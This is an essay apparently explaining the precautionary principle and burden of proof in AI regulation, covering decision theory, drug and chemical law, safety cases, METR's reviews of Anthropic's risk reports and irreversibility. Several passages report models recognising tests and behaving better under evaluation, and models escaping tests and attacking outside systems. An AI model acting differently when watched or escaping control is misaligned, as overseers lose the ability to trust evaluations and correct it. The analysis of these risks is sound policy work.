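The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Steel's survey of past cases, in which officials repeatedly delayed while serious harm continued. In supposed examples of excessive precaution, he found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had taken mild, easily reversed steps, such as a warning label on American products containing the sweetener saccharin. Steel thinks this happens because the people who gain from an activity tend to be influential and to gain soon, whereas the harm is uncertain, distant or in the future.

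The weak form can also have legal force when other laws require protection. In 2018 the General Court of the European Union upheld restrictions on several pesticides and described the precautionary principle as a general principle of EU law.

Still, the critics are right that the weak form can't determine which policy to choose. In the worked example, it rules out the argument that the company may release the model because nobody has proved it dangerous. But a company that has weighed a 5 per cent chance of danger and decided to release anyway has not used uncertainty as an excuse, so the Rio Declaration gives no grounds for objecting.

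Steel makes a similar complaint about Gardiner's version, arguing that its conditions describe easy decisions, in which a precaution reliably prevents a catastrophe with little sacrifice and almost any sensible rule would support it. Real policy usually involves hard trade-offs. Many people who want to proceed with AI, for example, expect it to cure diseases and end poverty. They care a great deal about gains above the minimum, so Gardiner's second condition fails for them, and his rule gives them no reason to wait.

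### Is the principle incoherent?

In 2006 Peterson published a more technical objection. He proved that even a minimal version of the principle contradicts other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the argument, which has four premises:

1. If two options could lead to equally bad disasters, and one is sufficiently more likely to do so, people should prefer the other. Negligible chances don't count.
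2. When the good outcomes of an option get worse, some reduction in the chance of disaster makes up for this exactly.
3. People should not prefer an option to one that does at least as well in every circumstance.
4. People can rank all the options consistently.

The conflict is mainly between the first two premises. One plan might have a 1 per cent chance of disaster, and another a 2 per cent chance but better prospects if all goes well. The first premise implies that people should prefer the safer plan. The second implies that some set of prospects would make the two plans equally good. Nobody can prefer one plan to another and also rank them equally. Peterson concluded that the precautionary principle can't be a rule for choosing actions, though it might guide beliefs or limit the kinds of rule that people use.

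Boyer-Kassem objects that the proof requires a list of possible outcomes, but the principle matters most when people lack such a list, as they did with CFCs. He also finds the second premise unfair because it simply denies the idea behind precaution, that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to make up for.

His other objection is that the first premise compares only the most likely disaster for each option. Suppose a repair team at a leaking nuclear plant can use one of two methods. The first could kill the team in only one way, with a probability of 10 per cent, and the second could kill them in five separate ways, with a probability of 4 per cent each. A cautious person would choose the first method, because its total risk is 10 per cent rather than 20. Peterson's premise favours the second, because it compares 10 per cent with 4.

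The argument continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*. In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) replied that he could answer each objection and that the principle was "(still) incoherent" as a decision rule. In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) stood by his objections.

Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) strengthened Peterson's side by proving that a contradiction remains even if people can't compare all outcomes or all probabilities. The contradiction requires only one pair of options in which the one sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. Stewart also doubts that the principle has any interesting use when people can't specify the relevant outcomes even roughly.

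Anyone who keeps the first premise must therefore hold that no benefit could justify a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe. That position is consistent but very demanding. If a chance of one in 1,000 is not negligible and doubling it is a sufficient increase, a society would have to refuse a cure for cancer that raised the chance of catastrophe from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. Most people who want to wait for safety ask for proof up to a threshold, so they already accept some trade-offs and don't need the premise.

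The theorem doesn't affect Rio, which is not a rule for choosing actions. Gardiner's version largely avoids the problem because it applies where people can't judge the probabilities well and care little for further gains. Steel's probably does too, since it lets people adjust the precaution to the case instead of always ranking options by their chance of disaster. The theorem is a problem for Peterson's own rule of eliminating options if people use that rule as a complete guide, because no benefit can restore an eliminated option.

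Stewart suggests a way to combine trade-offs with caution. People first keep every option with the highest expected value under at least one credible estimate of the probabilities. From these, they choose the one that does best under its most unfavourable credible estimate. In the worked example, suppose credible estimates of the danger range from 5 to 20 per cent. Release is best at the low end and staged release at the high end, but holding is never best, so the company rules it out. At 20 per cent, release has an expected value of zero and staged release has an expected value of 36, so the company should stage the release.

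If credible estimates run up to 60 per cent, holding remains an option and is chosen, because the other two options have negative expected values at 60 per cent. If the estimates run only from 1 to 8 per cent, release is the only option left. Stewart mentions that other philosophers reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. That suits someone who thinks precaution should come before everything else, but it again rules out trade-offs.

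### Far-fetched threats

If the precautionary principle applies to threats that are merely possible, it can justify almost anything. People can imagine a catastrophe resulting from either releasing an AI model or withholding it. The principle would then count against both choices, so it couldn't guide the decision.

The usual remedy is a *de minimis* threshold, a level of probability or evidence below which people ignore a danger. Peterson's rule needs one because otherwise any nonzero chance of the danger would rule out an option. Wingspread would need one too. Gardiner already requires outcomes to be realistic, and people who use Steel's version can exclude fanciful dangers by setting the knowledge condition high enough.

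But Steel points out that a threshold doesn't solve Sunstein's problem, since a precaution's own harms may also be likely enough to meet it. Kaivanto adds that judging a probability without considering the stakes is a mistake. Max More's test for restrictions has the same weakness, because it could lead officials to dismiss a small chance of an enormous disaster.

Another approach is to ask whether a threat is plausible before asking how probable it is. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik wants scientific arguments for taking a threat seriously, such as precedents or analogies with known cases. This helps with AI, where probabilities are hard to estimate. Models have escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, which is a precedent for some kinds of loss of control, though it doesn't show how likely a much larger disaster is.

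### Counting both kinds of error

Opponents of precaution invoke an "innovation principle", which a group of industrial companies in Europe has promoted since 2013. Under this principle, EU institutions should fully assess how any proposed regulation would affect innovation. Some critics regard it as a lobbying device for weakening precaution. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because the precautionary principle requires officials to consider the harm from permitting a dangerous technology and the innovation principle requires them to consider the benefits lost by blocking a safe one.

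His model treats a regulator as someone reading an imperfect test. The regulator has to decide how alarming a result must be before blocking the technology, and the best threshold is this ratio:

(chance that it is safe × cost of wrongly blocking it) ÷ (chance that it is dangerous × cost of wrongly permitting it)

In the first version of the example, the ratio for choosing between full release and holding is (0.95 × 100) ÷ (0.05 × 400), or 4.75. The regulator should block the model only if the test result is at least 4.75 times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. If the ratio is extremely low, the regulator should block the technology at once, because hardly any result could be reassuring enough. If the ratio is extremely high, the regulator should permit the technology at once. For ratios in between, Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring.

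The strong forms don't fit this model. Someone who thinks that no benefit could justify a risk to nature, or that no speculative danger could justify slowing innovation, is in effect treating one of the errors as infinitely bad, so they can't use the ratio to reach a compromise.

The model helps organise the dispute about AI but doesn't settle it. Kaivanto acknowledges that opposing groups will contest the costs and probabilities. He also thinks the method doesn't work for general-purpose AI models, because they have so many uses that nobody can list all the possible errors and their costs. He therefore supports "regulatory sandboxes", which are limited trials supervised by a regulator, for particular applications of AI but not for general-purpose models.

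Poor tests make agreement harder still. Suppose one person puts the chance of danger at 5 per cent and another at 40 per cent. With the same costs, their ratios are 4.75 and 0.375. A very good test could bring them to the same decision, because a strong enough result would outweigh their initial difference. But if the test reveals nothing, or if they don't trust it, the first should permit the model and the second should block it. This is becoming a practical problem for AI, since models increasingly detect when someone is testing them.

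Amodei and Lifland could both accept the weak precautionary principle, since neither treats uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. They disagree about how dangerous AI would remain after a modest slowdown, and they can't settle that by consulting the Rio Declaration or the Wingspread Statement.

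## Who must prove what, and how strongly

Amodei and Lifland disagree about a danger that neither can measure well, and the burden of proof determines whose position prevails in the meantime. If developers bear the burden, they must show that a technology is safe enough before anyone uses it. When the burden falls on objectors instead, people may use the technology until someone shows that it is too dangerous.

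A burden of proof means little until people settle which claim the party bearing it must prove, how strong the proof has to be, and who judges it.

The effect of placing the burden of proof on one side depends on how strong the proof must be. Suppose everyone agrees that a new AI model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the developer has to show only that the model is more likely safe than dangerous, it can release the model. If objectors have to show only that the chance of danger exceeds 1 per cent, they can stop the release. So a rule that places the burden on the developer can be more permissive than one that places it on objectors.

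What a developer must prove matters just as much. It might have to show that a model is harmless, that the model's benefits exceed its harms, or that it adds little to the dangers of models already on sale. A weak rule might require only that the developer run certain tests, and a developer could meet that requirement with a dangerous model.

### How drug and chemical producers came to bear the burden

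Under a 1938 American law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but it could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in many countries, Congress required the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold, so a drug now stayed off the market if the regulator did nothing. Congress also required companies to show through well-controlled studies that the drug worked.

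The company pays for the trials and the FDA judges the results. The company has to prove a fairly modest claim, that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. This is why the FDA approves cancer drugs with side effects that it would not accept in a headache pill.

The European Union made a similar change for chemicals. Until 2007, about 100,000 substances that had been on the market by 1981 could stay there without new tests, and the authorities had to investigate any that worried them. In more than a decade, they selected only 141 of these substances for full assessment. Newer substances did need tests, so companies had a reason to keep using old, unexamined ones.

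The EU replaced this system with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. Any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply data on its hazards, and larger quantities require more data. A company without the data cannot legally sell the substance. By the last major deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

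REACH splits the burden of proof between companies and the authorities. If the EU puts a very hazardous substance on its authorisation list, companies have to stop using it unless they show either that they control the risks adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risks and no suitable alternative exists. But the authorities generally have to show that the risk is unacceptable before they can restrict a substance that is not on the list.

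The burden of proof also affects who gathers evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arcuri argues that producers who must show that their products are safe will look for information, whereas producers whose products are presumed safe may deliberately avoid it. American chemicals law had this problem for 40 years. Under a 1976 act, the Environmental Protection Agency needed some evidence that a chemical might be dangerous before it could order a company to test it, and a company that had never tested its product could provide little such evidence. Congress relaxed the requirement in 2016.

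Producers who gather the evidence still have an interest in what it shows. When the EU's chemicals agency has checked registrations in detail, it has often found that companies left out required safety information. So putting the burden of proof on producers works only if somebody competent reads what they submit and can reject it.

### Why safety is hard to prove

A single disaster can show that a technology is dangerous. Successful trials can put an upper limit on how often it fails, but no number of them can show that it will never fail.

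Suppose an AI model has the same probability *p* of failing in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. When *p* is small, it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 3,000 patients take a new drug and none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. To show that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

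A failure rate of one in a million may not be good enough either. A model that handles a billion requests a day would still fail 1,000 times a day, which is excellent if a failure means a wrong date but terrible if it means helping someone make a biological weapon. At $10 a trial, the three million trials needed to show a rate below one in a million would cost $30 million, which a large AI company can afford, but showing a rate below one in a billion would cost $30 billion.

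The bound also depends on assumptions, including that the trials are independent. Three million variations on 1,000 basic scenarios aren't independent, because a model that handles one version of a scenario well will probably handle the others well too.

A bigger problem arises if the model can tell when someone is testing it. Suppose it recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in them. Only the other 300,000 trials then provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, so the upper bound rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. The developer may not know what share of the tests the model recognises.

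Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests did not overstate their safety. Telling a model that it was being tested did not significantly change its score. Telling it the test's purpose changed the score a lot, and a correct purpose moved it in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. A model's score therefore depends partly on what it infers about the test's purpose. This explanation for the gap is a concern, because a future model that infers the purpose correctly more often could do better in tests than in real use.

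Toxicologists have a similar problem when they have only tested a chemical on animals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually take a dose that seems acceptable for animals and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. AI developers have no comparable factor for turning test results into a safe limit. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is only starting to track the gap between tests and use.

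Conditions also change after release. Users connect the model to new tools and give it new jobs, and attackers search for requests that make it misbehave. A failure rate of one in a million offers little protection if an attacker can find a request that triggers the failure and send it repeatedly.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes an attempt to avoid counting failures. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, hope to watch structure form inside a model during training and use it to calculate how often the model would fail catastrophically. Developers could then train the model to reduce that figure without needing to observe a catastrophic failure. But the method is still a research programme, and the calculation would need a description of the situations the model will face, so changing conditions would remain a problem.

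### Safety cases

Since no single kind of evidence is enough, many people who work on AI safety want developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. The idea comes from older dangerous industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring a safety case for every offshore installation. The operator starts with an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and supports each with tests, calculations or operating experience. A regulator then decides whether to accept the case.

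For AI, the main attraction of a safety case is that a developer can combine different sorts of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, which are deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour. A safety case can also avoid some hard questions. If a model can't break into a well-defended network even with expert help, the developer doesn't need to know whether it would try. Once a more capable model can break in, the developer has to show that safeguards would stop it or that it can be trusted not to try.

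Critics of safety cases object that the people who write them know in advance what conclusion they want. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is, and that they should look for ways it could be unsafe. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. He concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger.

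Anthropic has published some of the most detailed arguments of this kind for AI. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later face under its own safety policy. They examined misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and judged the risk that it would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

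The next summer's version, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), is much longer and divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. One is that the models probably don't have strong abilities that they are hiding. Another is that unnoticed severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

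Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose four checks each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If the checks fail independently, all four will miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. But if they all fail whenever the model recognises a test, and it does so 30 per cent of the time, all four will still miss it 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

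### Outsiders examine a safety claim

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In it, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

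Jurkovic and colleagues nevertheless called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that the company withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

One can consistently accept a conclusion while rejecting the proof. Anthropic succeeded if it had to show only that low risk was more likely than not, but failed if it had to show this with methods capable of revealing a higher risk. The second standard is more useful, because people learn little about whether a model is safe from a result that would look much the same if the model were dangerous.

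Models' limited ability is also only a temporary reason for confidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic itself has become less confident, raising its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also disclosed that one of its automated filters for chemical and biological dangers had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, which shows that a company can sincerely vouch for a safeguard that isn't working.

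METR had found similar weaknesses before. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but described several of the supporting claims as weak. METR agreed partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence a developer can't offer before release. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a separate argument, that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low.

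The weight these reviews deserve depends partly on what METR could see and what Anthropic let it publish. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers advance faster. Readers often can't check the reasons for METR's conclusions.

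Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for outsiders as the solution to this problem. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it has started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The update also says that evaluators should have expertise and not own shares in the company they evaluate.

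In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly answers no, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. The blunt October review suggests that these ties don't prevent criticism. But Gyges is right about authority. A drug company that fails to persuade the FDA can't sell its drug, whereas Anthropic could keep using its models after METR had called the supporting argument inadequate.

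### What people have demanded of AI developers

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The companies did not pause. Under the letter's proposal, they and independent experts would have used the time to develop rules ensuring that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and outside experts would have checked that companies followed the rules.

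The phrase comes from criminal law, where the prosecution bears the burden of proof. The letter put that burden on developers instead. It also called for confidence to increase with the size of a system's possible effects, which is sensible, but it didn't specify how safe a system had to be. One developer might be 95 per cent sure that its model fails less than once in a million uses, and another 95 per cent sure that its model fails less than once in a hundred. They are equally confident, but the second model could be much more dangerous. A usable standard needs to specify both the level of confidence and the maximum failure rate.

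The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* makes scientific consensus and public support the test instead. Consensus is a way to judge evidence that no formula can summarise, but the statement doesn't specify who would decide when scientists have reached one, and a determined minority could dispute it for years. Public support is a separate test of whether people accept the risk, and they could reasonably refuse even a small one.

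AI companies have mostly set their own standards. Typically, a company names a dangerous ability and promises stronger safeguards or a fuller safety argument once a model reaches it. Companies must therefore prove more as models become more capable, but this also leads to arguments over whether a model has reached the threshold. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. The company itself decides such unclear cases. It can also change the thresholds, and Anthropic lists changes to two of them since its previous report, one for automating AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons.

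The EU's AI Act gives the final decision to a public authority. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and a developer who disagrees must provide well-supported arguments. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

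A general-purpose model doesn't need the Commission's approval before release, whereas a new drug needs the FDA's. The Commission can demand further safety measures once its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The developer has to produce evidence from the start, but the Commission has to justify stepping in. The act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it offers less protection against accidents during development.

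A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would require much more of the government. Officials could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, accused the company of creating an "enormously high bar" for the government and overriding significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better but defended the company's overall record. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws.

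There is a case for involving a judge, since officials who can block models might otherwise use that power against companies they dislike. The word "imminent" is harder to defend. A model that slowly helps criminals build a weapon may pose no imminent risk until shortly before they finish it. Officials would also need evidence that is under the developer's control.

| Proposal or rule | Who has to show something | What they have to show | Who judges |
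|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 letter | Developers | Systems are safe "beyond a reasonable doubt" | Independent experts |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Those who want to build it | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Nobody specified |
| Anthropic's thresholds | The company | Safeguards and risk are acceptable for the model's abilities | The company, with outside reviews |
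| EU AI Act | Developers supply evidence; the Commission justifies intervention | Serious and substantiated concern, before the Commission demands further safety measures | The Commission, subject to the EU courts |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court |

These rules differ most when the evidence is poor. Suppose a new model passes every test, but outside reviewers think the tests would have missed a serious danger. The developer could not release it under the letter's standard. Under the AI Act, the developer could release it, and the Commission could investigate and perhaps demand changes. Under the draft bill, the government would almost certainly lose in court, because doubts about a test don't show that a catastrophe is imminent.

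### Should developers bear the burden?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses international law to argue for stricter rules. It claims that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of that law, and combines it with the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. Many experts think AI could cause human extinction. The paper concludes that governments must act to reduce this danger even though scientists disagree about its probability.

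If this is correct, governments have a duty not to simply wait for proof of danger. But we need a further argument to show that they must pass the burden of proof on to developers. A government might instead fund its own testing, or require companies to report accidents. International judges have been cautious about shifting the burden. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river, the International Court of Justice accepted that a precautionary approach might help it interpret the two countries' treaty, but said that this did not reverse the burden of proof.

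The practical case for placing the burden on developers is stronger. They profit from the technology, know most about it, and can run tests that outsiders can't. If a lack of evidence counts in their favour, they have little reason to look for problems.

Opponents reply that such a rule will halt progress, because nobody can prove that anything is safe. Most supporters ask for proof only up to a threshold, but that answers the objection only if developers can reach the threshold. If a regulator required 95 per cent confidence that a model would fail catastrophically less than once in a billion uses, and the model could recognise tests, no company could comply at present. The rule would amount to a ban until somebody invented better methods. A ban might be the right policy, and some supporters would welcome one, but they should then defend it as a ban and count what people lose while it lasts.

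The same criticism applies to a burden that objectors can't meet. If officials have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent, and only the company holds the evidence, the rule in effect permits almost everything.

Any default favors one side. Regulators might examine 100 new models and find clear evidence that 60 are safe and ten are dangerous, with the other 30 in doubt. The burden of proof affects only those 30. Suppose three of them are in fact dangerous and, as in the earlier example, each safe model brings 100 units of benefit and each dangerous one does 400 units of harm. Blocking all 30 would then prevent 1,200 units of harm but give up 2,700 units of benefit, so the objectors should bear the burden. If each dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, blocking all 30 would prevent 3,000 units, which is more than the benefit lost, so the developers should bear it.

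Better evidence would leave fewer doubtful cases, whichever side wins when the evidence is inconclusive. Governments can therefore require developers to produce evidence without also ruling against them whenever it is inconclusive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a shared burden of this kind, in which developers supply information about their product and anyone who wants to restrict it offers at least some evidence of serious or irreversible harm. REACH takes roughly this approach for most chemicals. It reserves the heavier burden for a short list of substances, including some that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Proof that those substances are harmful could come too late to remove them.

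## Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

If a company releases a chemical that stays in the soil for centuries, proof of harm comes too late to be of much use. Supporters of waiting often rely on cases like this. They argue that a society can drop a precaution that proves unnecessary but can't undo this kind of harm. The argument is strong for some technologies and fails for others, partly because people use "irreversible" in several senses.

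In one sense every loss is irreversible. Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but it doesn't justify a special principle of protection. Irreversibility matters for policy only when the harm is serious and undoing it is impossible or far too expensive. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. People can replant a cleared forest, for example, but the new one may lack some of the old one's species.

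### Bodies, information and institutions

Some harm is physically irreversible. Nobody can revive the dead, and some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries.

Information can also be impossible to take back. An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A company that runs a model on its own computers can quickly change or withdraw it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately, and deleting the original file won't affect the copies. Deleting a published recipe for a more contagious virus wouldn't affect existing copies either. Publication removes one way of stopping harm later, though it isn't a harm in itself.

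Institutional irreversibility develops more slowly, as people and firms come to depend on a technology. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the resulting problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in a 1980 book. He wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. In his example, governments in 1908 could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution that cars would cause.

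Control gets harder partly because some people gain a stake in keeping the technology. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, these groups obstruct controls even after experience has shown which controls would help. Suppose a firm replaces its bookkeepers with an AI model. After five years the bookkeepers have found other work, the new staff have never done the accounts by hand, and the firm will oppose any rule that takes the model away. Going back would still be physically possible, but very expensive.

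Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply, not to refuse new technology. This preference usually means many small units instead of a few huge ones, low fixed costs, and several alternatives in use at once. The firm in the example could keep two bookkeepers and buy from more than one AI supplier. This flexibility costs money every year, and firms in close competition will be tempted to save that money.

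The dilemma is easy to overstate. Genus and Stirling note that people can learn from earlier decisions of the same type before they know much about the new technology. Governments can also sometimes control a technology after it is in wide use, as they did when they banned leaded petrol and CFCs.

### Putting a number on waiting

Economists can calculate the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop a wild area when nobody yet knows what it will be worth. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a proposed ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. The averages leave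 out what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information.

Suppose a society can adopt a technology now or wait one period. Adopting now yields 10 units of benefit in the first period. In the second, the technology yields 40 units if it is safe (probability 0.7) and loses 60 if it is harmful (probability 0.3).

| Choice | Total if safe | Total if harmful | Expected value |
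|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 50 | −50 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then choose | 40 | 0 | 28 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt | 40 | −60 | 10 |
| Adopt now, withdraw in time if harmful | 50 | 10 | 38 |

Adopting irreversibly is worth 10 + 28 − 18 = 20, since 28 is 70 per cent of 40 and 18 is 30 per cent of 60. A cost-benefit analysis that compared only "adopt now" with "never adopt" would favour adoption. But a society that waits to learn whether the technology is safe can adopt it only if it is, which is worth 28. Waiting gives up the immediate 10 units but avoids an expected loss of 18.

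Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. With E standing for expected value, it is:

quasi-option value = E[value of the best choice once the truth is known] − value of the best choice based on averages alone

In the example this is 28 − 10 = 18. It can never be negative, because people are free to ignore what they learn.

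Waiting is only 8 units better than adopting now, although the quasi-option value is 18. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates these two quantities and shows how to use each. A society should adopt now only if doing so is worth more than the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to adopt later without new information. Here that sum is 18 + 10 = 28, which exceeds the 20 units from adopting now. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead applies the term to the net gain, which would be 8.

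The result in favour of waiting is fairly sensitive to the numbers chosen. Adopting at once would be better if adoption yielded more than 18 units straight away. A lower chance of harm can also favour adopting now. At 10 per cent, adopting now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 36, even though adoption is just as irreversible as before.

The case for waiting also depends on what people can learn during the delay. If they have only an even chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth 19, slightly less than the 20 from adopting now. If only use can reveal the danger, waiting without any trials is worth 10.

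Reversibility makes the biggest difference. A society that can adopt now and withdraw the technology before it does harm gets 38 units, more than it could by waiting. If it loses 20 units by withdrawing, adopting now is still worth 32, and waiting is better only if the loss exceeds about 33. So it can be worth spending a good deal on ways to undo adoption. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends this for AI, together with small experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit them.

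The example treats adoption as all or nothing, but a society can usually choose how much to adopt. Economists disagree about how far the result extends to such choices. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) write that earlier work suggested the prospect of learning often does not justify a smaller commitment now. They found that several of these supposed exceptions disappear on closer analysis, and that the real ones are probably unimportant in practice.

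Few studies have estimated how large quasi-option value is in real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of value, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. Something similar may be true of AI. People who disagree about whether the chance of serious harm is 1 per cent or 30 per cent will usually reach different decisions, however carefully they value the option to wait.

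### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) that this kind of calculation fails when the possible loss is total. A gambler can recover from losing half his money but not from losing all of it, because he has nothing left to bet. They call a total loss ruin and apply the idea to whole societies and ecosystems.

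Taleb and colleagues mainly argue that a small risk of ruin, repeated often enough, makes ruin almost certain. If each trial has a 1 per cent chance of ruin, as in the earlier example of 100 technologies, the chance of surviving *n* independent trials is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37 per cent after 100 trials and less than 1 per cent after 500. Each gamble may look reasonable on its own, but the reasoning that justifies one also justifies the next. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as though ruin were inevitable.

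The conclusion follows only if people keep taking the risk and the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. A society that takes a 1 per cent risk once has a 99 per cent chance of surviving it. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each time, the society has about a 98 per cent chance of surviving however many times it takes the risk. But if the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles each time, the chance of surviving ten rounds is only about 28 per cent. AI companies keep building new models, so the risk is taken repeatedly. People disagree about whether it will grow or shrink, since greater capability could raise the risk of each new model while better safety methods could lower it.

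Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, so no finite benefit could justify even a tiny chance of it. This argument has the same problem as Jonas's absolute ban, because refusing a technology can also carry a tiny chance of ruin, and nobody can weigh two infinite losses against each other. Taleb and colleagues reply that some risks are practically zero, because life on Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. The reply is sensible, but someone still has to judge which risks are large enough to count.

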